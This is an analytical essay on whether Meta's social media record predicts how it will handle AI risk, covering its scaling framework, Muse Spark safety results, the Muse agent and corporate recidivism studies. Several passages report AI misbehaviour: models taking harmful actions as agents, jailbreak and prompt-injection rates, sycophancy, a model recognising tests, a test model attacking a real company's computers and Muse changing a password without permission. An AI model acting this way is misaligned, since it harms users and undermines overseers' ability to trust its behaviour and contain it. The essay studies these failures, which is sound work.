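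In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over claims that its facial recognition system had broken an Illinois law by collecting face data without permission. The next year it turned off the system, which recognised people in photos, and deleted more than a billion face templates, citing public concern and uncertainty about regulation. Texas won a further $1.4 billion in 2024, too late to have caused the shutdown.

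The best evidence that legal pressure works comes from the New Mexico judgment. Biedscheid found that Meta "made significant improvements to adolescent protections on its platforms" during the litigation. He had just ruled against the company, so he had no reason to flatter it. The timing also fits. Meta's researchers recommended private accounts for all teenagers in 2019, and Meta made them the default in 2024, when dozens of states were suing it. New laws abroad and bad publicity added to the pressure, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. But without any outside pressure, it is hard to see why Meta would have waited five years and then acted.

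This weakens the version of the argument from Meta's record that relies on penalties. Past fines were often too small or too late, but Meta responded to the prospect of trials and detailed orders. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, called the multistate settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works".

The orders also constrain Meta in ways its voluntary promises didn't. In New Mexico, Meta can't weaken the required protections during the five-year period unless the state or the court agrees, whereas in January 2025 it changed its moderation rules simply by announcing the change. It must hide like counts by default, after years of offering this as an option that under 1% of people used. Outsiders will check whether Meta has done what it promised.

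There is little evidence yet on whether the new limits protect anyone. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the option of a feed without personalised ranking, and until about the end of February 2027 to make most of the other changes.

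## How Meta has handled AI risk so far

If Meta's social media record is a good guide to its conduct with AI, it should support predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The earlier episodes suggest five:

- Meta will release products with risks its staff already know about. Holding a product back until staff had fixed the problems would count against this.
- Engagement will win when it conflicts with safety. Evidence against this would be Meta accepting lower use of an AI product to make it safer.
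- Published figures will make Meta's products look safer than they are. Publishing bad results would count against this.
- Voluntary limits will loosen when they get in the way. They would have to hold, or tighten, as the models improve for this to be wrong.
- Fixes will follow outside pressure. Fixing problems before outsiders complained would count against this.

Most of the evidence comes from the eight months since Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026. That is a short time, given that the abuse of Facebook's developer platform took years to come out. So far the predictions have been fairly accurate about ordinary harms such as lost privacy, and less accurate about catastrophic risk.

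### The rules for catastrophic risk

Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it in April 2026 and covers three risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It works roughly like this:

1. Staff and outside experts work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping people with little training to make a biological weapon.
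2. Staff test whether the model has the necessary abilities, usually before they add safeguards.
3. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk give the model a risk level.
4. If the level is high or critical, staff add safeguards and test whether these reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".
5. The executives ask for more work or approve the release.

| Risk level before safeguards | What the model could do | Meta's response now | Response in 2025 |
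|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Not contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Deploy | Release |
| High | Contribute substantially once released | Deploy with mitigations | Do not release |
| Critical | Contribute substantially while still in development, or make an attack possible that otherwise wouldn't be | Develop with mitigations | Stop |

Meta has softened its responses to risk, and it published the change on the day it launched Muse Spark, a model it rated high risk. This looks like Meta loosening a limit as soon as it became inconvenient, but Meta also lowered the threshold for its upper risk levels. The main standard used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. Muse Spark was about as good at biology as its rivals, so it could hardly have uniquely enabled a catastrophe. Under the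 old standard, Meta might have given it a lower rating and released it with fewer safeguards.

In the new framework, Meta also added loss of control as a risk, named the executives responsible and promised a safety report for each major release. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework of this kind, so Meta can't take full credit for having one.

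Some of the limits are loose. BioTIER is a set of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta's example of an acceptable model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of them. The minimum drops to 40% when testers use tricks to get past the refusals, so a model could answer 60% of the requests unsafely and still meet it. Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model only as far as is "commercially practicable".

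Both executives who make the decision work for Meta, and one of them, chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, also leads the division that builds the models. Meta has promised an independent board, which would add an outside check.

The framework also leaves gradual harms, and harms that Meta could partly repair, to Meta's other safety processes. Most of the harms in Meta's social media record were gradual, so even perfect compliance with the framework would be little evidence of how Meta will treat a chatbot that slowly makes a teenager more isolated.

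### What Meta published about Muse Spark

On launch day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 20 days later, gives detailed results that are less favorable.

Without safeguards, Muse Spark was substantially better than human experts at some biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting tasks, and Meta couldn't rule out that it would help someone make a weapon. With safeguards, the chatbot refused 98% of the dangerous BioTIER requests, compared with 59% to 95% for three rival models. Meta therefore judged the remaining risk acceptable.

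Muse Spark did badly on several other tests. In one, researchers place a model in an invented situation as an agent and count how often it takes harmful actions. Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's new framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score. Meta may have chosen that number after seeing the result, though there is no direct evidence of this. The rivals' scores show that a much stricter limit was possible.

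Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) showed large improvements. Lower figures are better on all four tests in the table.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Three rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions as an agent | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0–52.6% |
| Jailbreaks, prompts written to get past refusals | 25.2% | 0.5% | 0.5–51.0% |
| Prompt injection, instructions hidden in what an agent reads | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.5–3.3% |
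| Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear | 57.9% | 49.2% | 32.4–65.6% |

All of these figures come from the July report. In April Meta gave Muse Spark's jailbreak rate as 44.6%, so comparing the two reports directly would overstate the improvement, though it is still very large. No obvious scandal forced Meta to make these changes, but it had a commercial reason to make them, because few people would give their email password to an agent that strangers could hijack.

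Of these measures, sycophancy is the most closely related to engagement, since a chatbot built to keep people talking might flatter them. Muse Spark 1.1 flattered users less than its predecessor did, but more than the OpenAI and Anthropic models did. The test can't show whether Meta's desire for engagement affected these results.

Meta also published a finding that casts doubt on its own good results, which suggests it was not determined to publish only flattering figures. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model may behave better when it detects a test than in ordinary use. In Meta's follow-up, Muse Spark's output raised the possibility that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found that recognising a test affected the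 model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities.

The gaps in Meta's reporting are mostly in areas where its record is bad. Meta tested whether its chatbot followed its content rules, which cover child safety and violence, but published no figures for the results. It did publish a poor result on privacy. In a test of whether models share personal details only where appropriate, Muse Spark disclosed 78.3% of the details in at least one wrong context, by a deliberately pessimistic measure. GPT-5.4 scored 5.1%, though Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Muse Spark. Meta said in April that the test involved uses, such as acting as an agent, that didn't yet apply to its chatbot. The July report has no section on contextual privacy, and two months later Meta launched an agent that reads people's email.

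### How independent the testing was

Apollo Research ran its own tests on Muse Spark. Outside testers also found a handful of ways around the model's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of these weaknesses in its chatbot before launch. Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems, tested resistance to prompt injection for both reports.

Other outside involvement was more limited. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes a test of how models behave under pressure, which university researchers helped design and Meta's own scientists ran. The researchers' involvement makes it harder for Meta to design an easy test, but outsiders still depend on Meta to run it properly and report the result.

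Meta has also retested the model after changing it. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, though Meta repeated only the tests it thought most relevant.

### The test that broke into a real company

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's computers during a test. The model was supposed to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting security flaws in a practice system. Irregular, the firm running the test, had failed to block internet access, and the model attacked a real target instead.

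Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter in which she asked Zuckerberg who could authorise tests with weakened safeguards and whether anyone had been monitoring this test live. She credited Meta with sharing its early findings, but the news site The Information reported the story the same day, so Meta may not have chosen when to disclose them.

The breach is weak evidence about Meta in particular, because its contractor made the error and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused similar incidents. But it exposed a weakness in Meta's framework, which has no threshold for an AI system escaping containment and lists this as a danger that needs more research before Meta can set one. The safeguards that make a model acceptable for customers also do little when testers deliberately reduce them.

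### Why Meta delayed Muse, and how the delay ended

Zuckerberg's best evidence against the critics is that Meta delayed Muse, the personal agent it launched on 8 September 2026. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that he described the delay while rejecting calls for an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make AI safe. Kanchwala, in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, adds that he cited the risk of liability and Meta's work with external evaluators.

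The delay helped his argument, so his word alone wouldn't be strong evidence. But the *New York Times* confirmed in October that safety concerns had held Muse back for months. Its account of how the delay ended is much less favourable to him. 凤凰网科技's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, recounts that in August Zuckerberg called in Wang and Nat Friedman, who ran AI products. An agent from Instinct, a 14-person start-up, was quickly becoming popular. According to three people familiar with the meeting, Zuckerberg said Muse could launch despite the risks.

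Two of those people said Wang and Friedman knew about problems in recent tests. In one test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta denied that Instinct had changed its plans and said the delays had helped the company get everything right, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026).

Whether Meta released Muse with known risks depends on how well it had dealt with those problems by September, and the anonymous accounts don't settle that. Meta had certainly done serious work on safety. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta designed the system on the assumption that somebody might be attacking the agent:

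- Each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer, in a part that is isolated from the more sensitive data.
- The agent never sees the real passwords for the services it uses.
- A separate program, Sentinel, checks everything the agent tries to do in the outside world, and the agent can't override it.
- Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting a security flaw.

Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives didn't want Muse to ask about every small step, because people would start approving requests without reading them. That is a sensible safety argument, but asking less often also makes the product more pleasant to use. The decision therefore doesn't show whether Meta would have chosen safety or ease of use if the two had conflicted.

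The *Times* counted only a few safety problems in Muse's first weeks, when about 1.8 million people were using it each day. In November, BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) carried a Reuters report about internal posts by Meta employees. Muse had done things nobody had asked for, and the employees worried that it might be mixing up users' conversations and exposing private data. If they were right, the failure would resemble Meta's past privacy failures.

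Facebook took 20 months to close its developers' access to friends' data after deciding to do so, and left the access open while it waited. With Muse, Meta did its waiting before the launch, which is a real improvement. But if the *Times* is right, Zuckerberg ended the delay because of a competitor and not because staff had solved the problems. That supports the version of the argument about Meta's leaders, since the framework puts Wang in charge of approving releases and Zuckerberg made this decision himself. (Muse's problems with passwords and privacy were not catastrophic risks, so he wouldn't have broken the framework by doing so.)

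Meta published less about Muse Wonder, the stronger model it released in October. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again couldn't rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Meta called Muse Wonder its most aligned model so far, but at launch it said only that the full safety report would come "soon". Meta's framework requires such reports "in a timely manner", which sets no deadline.

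### Chatbots and children

Meta's chatbots are the closest it has come to repeating its social media problems. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document whose rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said those passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

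According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, so one careless employee can't be the whole explanation. But it was more than 200 pages long, and some of them may not have read every example. Meta's staff had considered how a chatbot should talk to a child in this situation and written down an unacceptable answer. Meta corrected it only after a journalist asked questions, which is good evidence for the prediction about outside pressure. The rule also fits the prediction about engagement, since flirtation may keep people talking, but we can't tell from its wording why somebody wrote it.

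A year later, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court included the chatbots in its order. The judge relied on expert testimony from May 2026, nine months after Meta had corrected its rules, so the correction didn't persuade him that the danger was over.

### How outsiders rate Meta

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes grades for AI developers' safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI got a D. The institute has strong views about AI, but outside experts assigned the grades, and they didn't give any company a good one.

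The grades came out before Meta's new framework and the Muse safety reports, so they are poor evidence about its conduct in 2026. They do show that Meta was behind the leading American developers when it began work on its current models. On the tests in Meta's July report, Muse Spark 1.1 is close to the OpenAI and Anthropic models and often safer than Google's. But Meta reported those results itself, and they measure model behavior rather than the company performance that the index grades.

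### How the predictions have done

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meta releases products with known risks | It delayed Muse for months, then reportedly launched it because of a competitor, soon after tests had found problems | Partly right |
| Engagement beats safety | The chatbot rules fit, but their motive is unknown, and sycophancy has fallen | Too little evidence |
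| Published figures flatter Meta | It published Apollo's finding and other bad results, but no figures on content safety | Mostly wrong on catastrophic risk, partly right on everyday harms |
| Voluntary limits loosen | Meta softened its responses to high and critical risk, but made those levels easier to reach and added loss of control | Mixed |
| Fixes follow outside pressure | Meta changed its chatbot rules and withdrew a Muse Image feature after criticism, but made Muse Spark much harder to attack without a scandal | Right for the chatbot rules and Muse Image, wrong for Muse Spark |

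## Whether a company's record predicts its conduct on a new risk

Eight months of Meta's AI conduct is too little to show whether its social media record is a good guide, but research on other companies covers far more time. In that research, past violations predict later ones, and modestly predict even violations of a different kind. None of it tested whether this holds for anything like catastrophic risk from AI.

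### How often large companies reoffend

In *White Collar Crime* (1949), the criminologist Edwin Sutherland examined the legal histories of America's 70 largest industrial and mercantile corporations. He classed 68 of them (97.1%) as repeat offenders, meaning they had at least two decisions against them. Sutherland covered about 45 years per company and found 980 decisions, an average of 14 each, but criminal courts had made only 158 of them (Simpson, 2019, *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime*). Some legal scholars objected that a civil or administrative ruling doesn't establish a crime. The same caution applies to Meta, whose record is mostly civil.

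Fourteen decisions in 45 years is about one every three years. A bad record was normal for companies of that size, so having reoffended barely distinguished any one of the 70 from the rest.

Studies of more ordinary companies give a different picture. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies that each covered at least five years. One of the American studies followed 3,385 companies from 1996 to 2013 and sorted them into three groups:

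| Pattern of cases over 18 years | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Never or almost never | Nearly 85% |
| Occasional | 12.5% |
| Frequent | 2.9% |

Even the frequent offenders had fewer cases over time. The study counted cases of accounting fraud, bribery, environmental violations and anti-competitive conduct, so a similar study of Meta would include the antitrust suit but miss nearly everything else critics complain about.

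In several of the studies, earlier violations predicted later ones, but some of this pattern may come from how regulators work. An inspector who finds a serious problem usually returns to see if the company has fixed it, and may find something else. Large companies also have more chances to break rules and to get caught. In one American study, companies with more facilities had more violations in total but fewer per facility. Meta has billions of users, so the number of its scandals should be judged relative to the scale of its activity.

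Public cases are also a small sample of what goes wrong. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* describes work by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who obtained companies' internal records. Public enforcement data suggest that a large American company commits proven misconduct about once every four years and four months. The internal records suggest it happens twice a week, or roughly 450 internal cases for each public one. Many of the internal cases may be minor. But with a gap that large, differences between companies' public records could largely reflect which companies had a leaker or faced a determined prosecutor.

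### Whether trouble in one area predicts trouble in another

Meta's record concerns privacy and teenagers, so repeated violations alone are not enough to predict its conduct on AI. A company that keeps breaking the same rule may be bad at only one thing. Connor (2010) studied 389 companies that had repeatedly joined international price-fixing schemes, and noted that the skills involved, such as negotiating with rivals when no contract is enforceable, pass easily from one division to another. Those skills would not help with a different kind of violation, such as hiding a pollution leak.

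Only one of the 33 studies analysed types of offence separately, and it found that mostly the same factors predicted each type, with some exceptions for antitrust. Kluin and colleagues also describe a re-analysis of data that Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager published in 1980. The data covered 582 large companies, more than 60% of which had faced a federal enforcement action within two years. The re-analysis sorted 1,415 violations into six areas of law and found a broad mix of violations in most industries. Oil refining and metal manufacturing were the most specialised.

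Accounting researchers have tested more directly whether misconduct in one area predicts misconduct in another. In *Profiling*, Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017) collected federal enforcement actions over product safety, competition, labour and the environment for 4,621 American companies. They ranked each company against others in its industry, averaged its ranks over five years, and checked whether a worse record predicted false or faulty financial statements. A record one standard deviation worse than average was associated with a 25% higher chance of SEC enforcement and a 12.5% higher chance of having to correct the accounts.

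Those are relative increases, so if 4 companies in 100 would normally face SEC enforcement, a 25% increase makes it 5 in 100. A bad record is some evidence that a company will face a new problem, but most companies with a bad record still wouldn't.

Kedia and colleagues also looked at chief executives who had moved between companies. The executive mattered, but a company's earlier violations still predicted misreporting after the researchers controlled for who was in charge. This gives some support to explanations based on a company's incentives or habits, as well as its leaders. The same test can't be run on Meta, which has had only one chief executive.

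*Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* covers 6,297 companies from 2000 to 2019. A company penalized for something unrelated to its accounts was about 7.5 percentage points more likely to correct its accounts in some later year, against an average of 22%. The study matched companies on industry, age and profitability, among other things, but its listed controls don't include size. Since big companies attract more penalties, size could explain part of the result.

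The same paper describes evidence that pressure on a company can move its misconduct elsewhere. After the workplace safety regulator penalised companies in one American state, they had fewer violations there and more in other states. If Meta behaved like this, the 2026 settlement could make Instagram safer for teenagers without making Meta's AI any safer.

### Why conduct lasts or changes

A company's conduct may persist because the same people run it or because the same choices still benefit it. Routines can also preserve that conduct after the people and incentives have changed. New employees learn which objections get a hearing and which forms they can fill in without thinking, and they keep following these habits after everyone who designed the system has left.

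In her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 and killed seven people, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers came to accept a known fault. On earlier flights, they had seen hot gas damage the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design didn't allow for any damage, but it seemed more acceptable each time the shuttle came home safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it can happen without anyone being greedy or dishonest. Any AI company could likewise come to accept agents that often do small things nobody asked for, if none of those things leads to disaster.

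Formal safeguards don't necessarily stop a bad routine. *Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture* (Hill and Shapira, 2026) points out that Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and Boeing all had well-funded compliance programmes and codes of ethics before their scandals. A written framework for AI risk is therefore limited evidence that a company will act on it.

A company's conduct can also change for good reasons. One study in Kluin and colleagues' review found less offending after a change of chief executive. Some studies of penalties find that new laws or criminal sanctions reduce reoffending, but others find little effect on pollution. A new activity can also bring in specialists with different habits, as happened when Meta hired a new AI research team. The new harm may hurt the company in a way that the old one didn't.

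### BP, from Texas City to the Gulf of Mexico

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, blamed failings at every level of the company, including a 25% cut in fixed spending. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, safety audits had reached BP's executives in London. Carolyn Merritt, who led the board, said the executives had nevertheless challenged their refineries in 2004 to cut budgets by another 25%.

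Merritt also said that BP's managers had relied on the wrong measure of safety, the rate of worker injuries, which mostly reflects falls and other small accidents. A refinery can have few of those while its pressure valves and alarms deteriorate.

BP cooperated with the investigation, promised large investments in safety and got a new chief executive in 2007. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) records 11 deaths and 17 injuries. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that one of the board's investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City because BP and the rig's operator, Transocean, had again focused on injury rates. Both companies had also had near-misses they could have learned from, according to the Los Angeles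 Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

This is a fairly close parallel to what critics fear from Meta. Refining and offshore drilling are different businesses with different staff, yet the same blind spot appeared in both. It also persisted after a change in leadership, which suggests that the problem went beyond one leader.

But in *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also criticized trade associations and government regulators for judging offshore safety largely by injuries. Somebody who had avoided BP because of Texas City and hired another oil company might have found the same practice there. BP said after the spill that it had made substantial changes across its operations. The board's twentieth-anniversary review of Texas City lists overflowing vessels as a recurring failure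 and cites, among other accidents, a later fatal fire at a Toledo refinery that BP part-owned.

### Microsoft's security drive and its later lapses

A company with a bad record can change its conduct, as Microsoft did on software security. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms, programs that spread themselves between computers, exploited flaws in its software. In January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, told staff in a memo to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while it trained programmers and searched existing code for flaws.

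The results took time, and two more damaging worms, Slammer and Blaster, hit Microsoft's products in 2003. The next year the company released an update that turned on the Windows firewall by default, and it began requiring security reviews during product development. A prediction in 2002 that Microsoft would keep neglecting security would have been mostly wrong by the end of the decade.

The improvement didn't last everywhere. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had drifted from the priorities in Gates's memo. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, then told staff to choose security when it conflicted with other work, much as Gates had in 2002.

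Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to change, because the businesses and governments that bought its software suffered visible damage from the worms. Most of the people harmed by Facebook and Instagram don't pay Meta, and its advertisers lose nothing when a teenager sleeps badly. With an AI agent, Meta's position is closer to Microsoft's, since users would notice if somebody hijacked the agent.

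BP and Microsoft illustrate how repetition and change happen, but two famous cases can't show how common either is.

### How far a record should move an estimate

Suppose someone wants to know whether Meta is unusually careless, meaning that it takes less care over risk than most similar companies would. The strength of the record as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of such a record if Meta is unusually careless ÷ chance of such a record if it isn't

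The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Someone who starts at even odds, or 1 to 1, and thinks the record is 1.5 times as likely from a careless company ends at 1.5 to 1, which is 60%. If the record is five times as likely from a careless company, the odds become 5 to 1, or 83%. The table also includes someone who starts out more trusting. All these figures are illustrative.

| Belief before looking at the record | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 5 |
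|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 27% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 83% |

Even if Meta's record looks terrible, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 if a company of ordinary care would be almost as likely to have the same record. Nearly all of Sutherland's 70 corporations had reoffended, so having reoffended would have had a ratio of about 1 among them.

In the study of corrected accounts, a penalty raised the chance of a later correction from an average of 22% to about 29%. The odds rose from 0.28 to 0.41, which suggests that a realistic ratio is roughly 1.4. Meta's record is much longer than a single penalty, so its ratio could be higher. But AI safety differs more from social media than one kind of legal compliance does from another, so the ratio could also be lower.

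Meta's episodes can be counted separately only if nothing except carelessness connects them. In that case, five episodes with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 7.6, enough to take someone from even odds to 88%. But the episodes also share Meta's enormous size, its advertising business and, in several cases, the same leaks and lawsuits. Any of these could give a company of ordinary care several bad episodes.

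### How similar companies would look under the same scrutiny

Ideally, investigators comparing Meta with its competitors would have the same access to those companies that leaks and court orders have given them to Meta. The lawsuits over young users come closest to this, because YouTube, TikTok and Snap faced many of the same claims.

In 2024 NPR reported on passages from a Kentucky lawsuit against TikTok that the state had failed to redact properly. TikTok had tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day, and their average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The company went ahead with the tool, and one document listed better public trust through media coverage as a measure of success. This closely resembles Meta's promotion of optional safety features that hardly anyone used. TikTok, like Meta, accused its opponents of picking misleading quotations.

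New Mexico sued Snap as well as Meta. Its complaint quotes an internal Snap estimate of about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a person's sexual images unless they pay or send more. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta negligent also found YouTube negligent.

Twitter and Facebook have faced similar privacy charges. In 2022, Twitter paid $150 million for targeting ads with phone numbers that people had provided for security, in breach of an earlier FTC order. The FTC had accused Facebook of the same practice in 2019.

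Some evidence distinguishes Meta from its competitors. Reuters reported that Meta staff had concluded in 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on its platforms than on Google. Instagram's former head of safety called its 17-strike limit very high for the industry. No competitor has an episode quite like Myanmar, although none was as dominant in a country where most people were new to the internet. These differences make a ratio above 1 reasonable, but there is so much similar conduct at other companies that a ratio near 1.5 is easier to defend than one near 5.

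AI companies that had never run a social network have also faced accusations of weakening their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax some requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The next month, critics accused Anthropic of narrowing a security standard shortly before releasing a model that had to meet it. Both companies defended their policies as responsible. If developers without Meta's history loosen their limits under competition, Meta's softer framework is weak evidence that its history is the cause.

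How much this comparison helps Meta depends on the decision at hand. A hospital choosing between AI suppliers needs to know whether Meta is worse than the others. A legislator deciding whether to regulate all of them needs to know whether companies in this position generally take enough care. If Meta's rivals would have behaved just as badly, the record is less useful to the hospital and more useful to the legislator. Lund and Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* gives the legislator another reason for concern, because it found that repeat offending by public companies is rising, and that repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders but pay smaller fines relative to their size.

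### Gradual harm and catastrophic risk

Most of the harm in Meta's record built up slowly, and experts still dispute how much of it Meta caused. A catastrophe caused by AI could differ greatly in how visible it is, who would bear the damage and whether it would hurt Meta itself.

A company has much more to measure with gradual harm than with catastrophic risk. Gradual harm is easy to miss in any one person, because a depressed teenager may have other reasons to be depressed. But a company with millions of users can run surveys and experiments, change the product and measure again. A model that could help someone build a weapon harms nobody in that way until someone uses it to do so, and years without an incident may mean that the safeguards work or that nobody capable has tried. BP's managers had plenty of data on small injuries but could learn little from it about the chance of a blowout.

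This difference makes it more worrying that Meta often acted after journalists, courts or regulators had put pressure on it. Acting late was bad for teenagers, but it could still protect those who joined later. If a company waits for outside pressure before dealing with a catastrophic risk, that pressure may come only after the catastrophe.

Liability for slow harm is hard to prove in court, because the plaintiff has to separate Instagram's effects from those of everything else in a person's life. A sudden disaster with an obvious source can cost a company far more. BP eventually put the cost of the Gulf spill at more than $60 billion, several times what Meta has agreed to pay the states. The prospect of such a cost should make a company more careful.

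That deterrent is weaker for extreme harms. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so $5 trillion in damage costs it no more than damage just large enough to bankrupt it. If a criminal used a downloaded copy of an open model, investigators might never identify the model, and even if they did, the developer would argue that the criminal was to blame.

There are two good reasons to expect Meta to take catastrophic risk more seriously than it took social comparison on Instagram. First, its executives and shareholders could do well while teenagers lost sleep, but they couldn't expect to escape a pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control. Second, engagement brought in revenue directly, whereas there is no obvious way to make money from a model that is better at helping terrorists.

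But a company harmed by a disaster still bears only part of the loss. In an example with invented numbers, suppose releasing a model early would earn a company worth $1.5 trillion an extra $20 billion, but would add a 0.1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $100 trillion of damage to everyone else.

expected loss to the company = 0.1% × $1.5 trillion = $1.5 billion

expected loss to everyone else = 0.1% × $100 trillion = $100 billion

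Releasing the model is profitable for the company and terrible for the world. Executives who value their own lives would have some reason not to release it, but they may also believe that a competitor will release a similar model anyway, or that the real risk is zero. BP had an enormous amount to lose from a blowout, but its managers still didn't look at the right measurements.

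## Whether critics use the record fairly

Critics usually cite Meta's record in letters, testimony or online posts, where nobody expects them to calculate how strong the evidence is. The better critics identify something in Meta's social media products that could recur in a chatbot, while the worse ones list accusations as if courts had upheld them all. Meta's leaders, who have made most of the arguments in the company's defence, have some of the same faults.

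### What critics have said about Meta's AI

American senators who cite Meta's record mostly argue from its incentives. Hawley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg in September that chatbots' harm to children was the predictable result of "the same playbook" that technology companies had used for social media. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Meta "consistently chooses growth and engagement metrics" over its most vulnerable users, according to Storyboard18. In a letter published by Senator Booker's office, four other senators called Meta's AI characters a continuation of the industry's habit of putting engagement first.

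Former employees more often blame Meta's leaders. In NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), Béjar, the former engineering director, says the company culture "that Mark had created" made it practically impossible to deliver safety features. Tech Digest reported that Cayce Savage, who had researched Meta's virtual reality products, told the Senate that the company "cannot be trusted to tell the truth" about their safety.

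Roy Austin (2026), Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, focuses on mechanisms that could lead to harm. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, he worries about cuts to the teams that used to raise ethical concerns, and about an assistant that advertisers could pay to steer its users. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, cite Meta's "Terrible Track Record" as a reason to distrust its use of AI to review the risks of new products.

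The attorneys general of 44 American states and territories come closest to the penalties version. "We've been down this road before," they wrote to 13 technology companies in August 2025, in a letter published by their national association (NAAG, 2025). They blamed the harm from social media partly on government watchdogs who had acted too slowly, an admission that is more credible because they are watchdogs themselves.

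The bluntest criticism is a short online post by the writer Dan Gardner (2026), who was responding to a Meta advertisement. By his account, the advertisement asked people to trust the company with AI because it had connected them through Facebook. He replied with a list of harms that included privacy invasions, undermined elections and ruined childhoods.

### Five statements compared

| Statement | Facts right? | Separates proof from allegation? | Compares Meta with similar companies? | Names a cause that carries over to AI? | Could Meta change the author's mind? |
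|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAG | Mostly | Only for chatbots | Yes | Engagement, briefly | Yes |
| Hawley | Mostly | Rarely | In general terms | Yes, in detail | Unclear |
| Yank-Jacobs | Partly | No | Only executives' words | No | No sign of it |
| Austin | Mostly | Yes | Barely | Yes | Probably |
| Gardner | Partly | No | No | No | No sign of it |

Gardner's list mixes well-documented harms with doubtful ones and doesn't distinguish between them. Facebook did lose control of its users' data, but there is little evidence that this changed the outcome of an election.

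Yank-Jacobs writes that Zuckerberg addicted teenagers "with little apparent thought for the consequences". But Meta's staff thought about the consequences a great deal, and some wrote to Zuckerberg about them. It would be more accurate, and more damaging, to say that he was warned and declined to act on several of the warnings.

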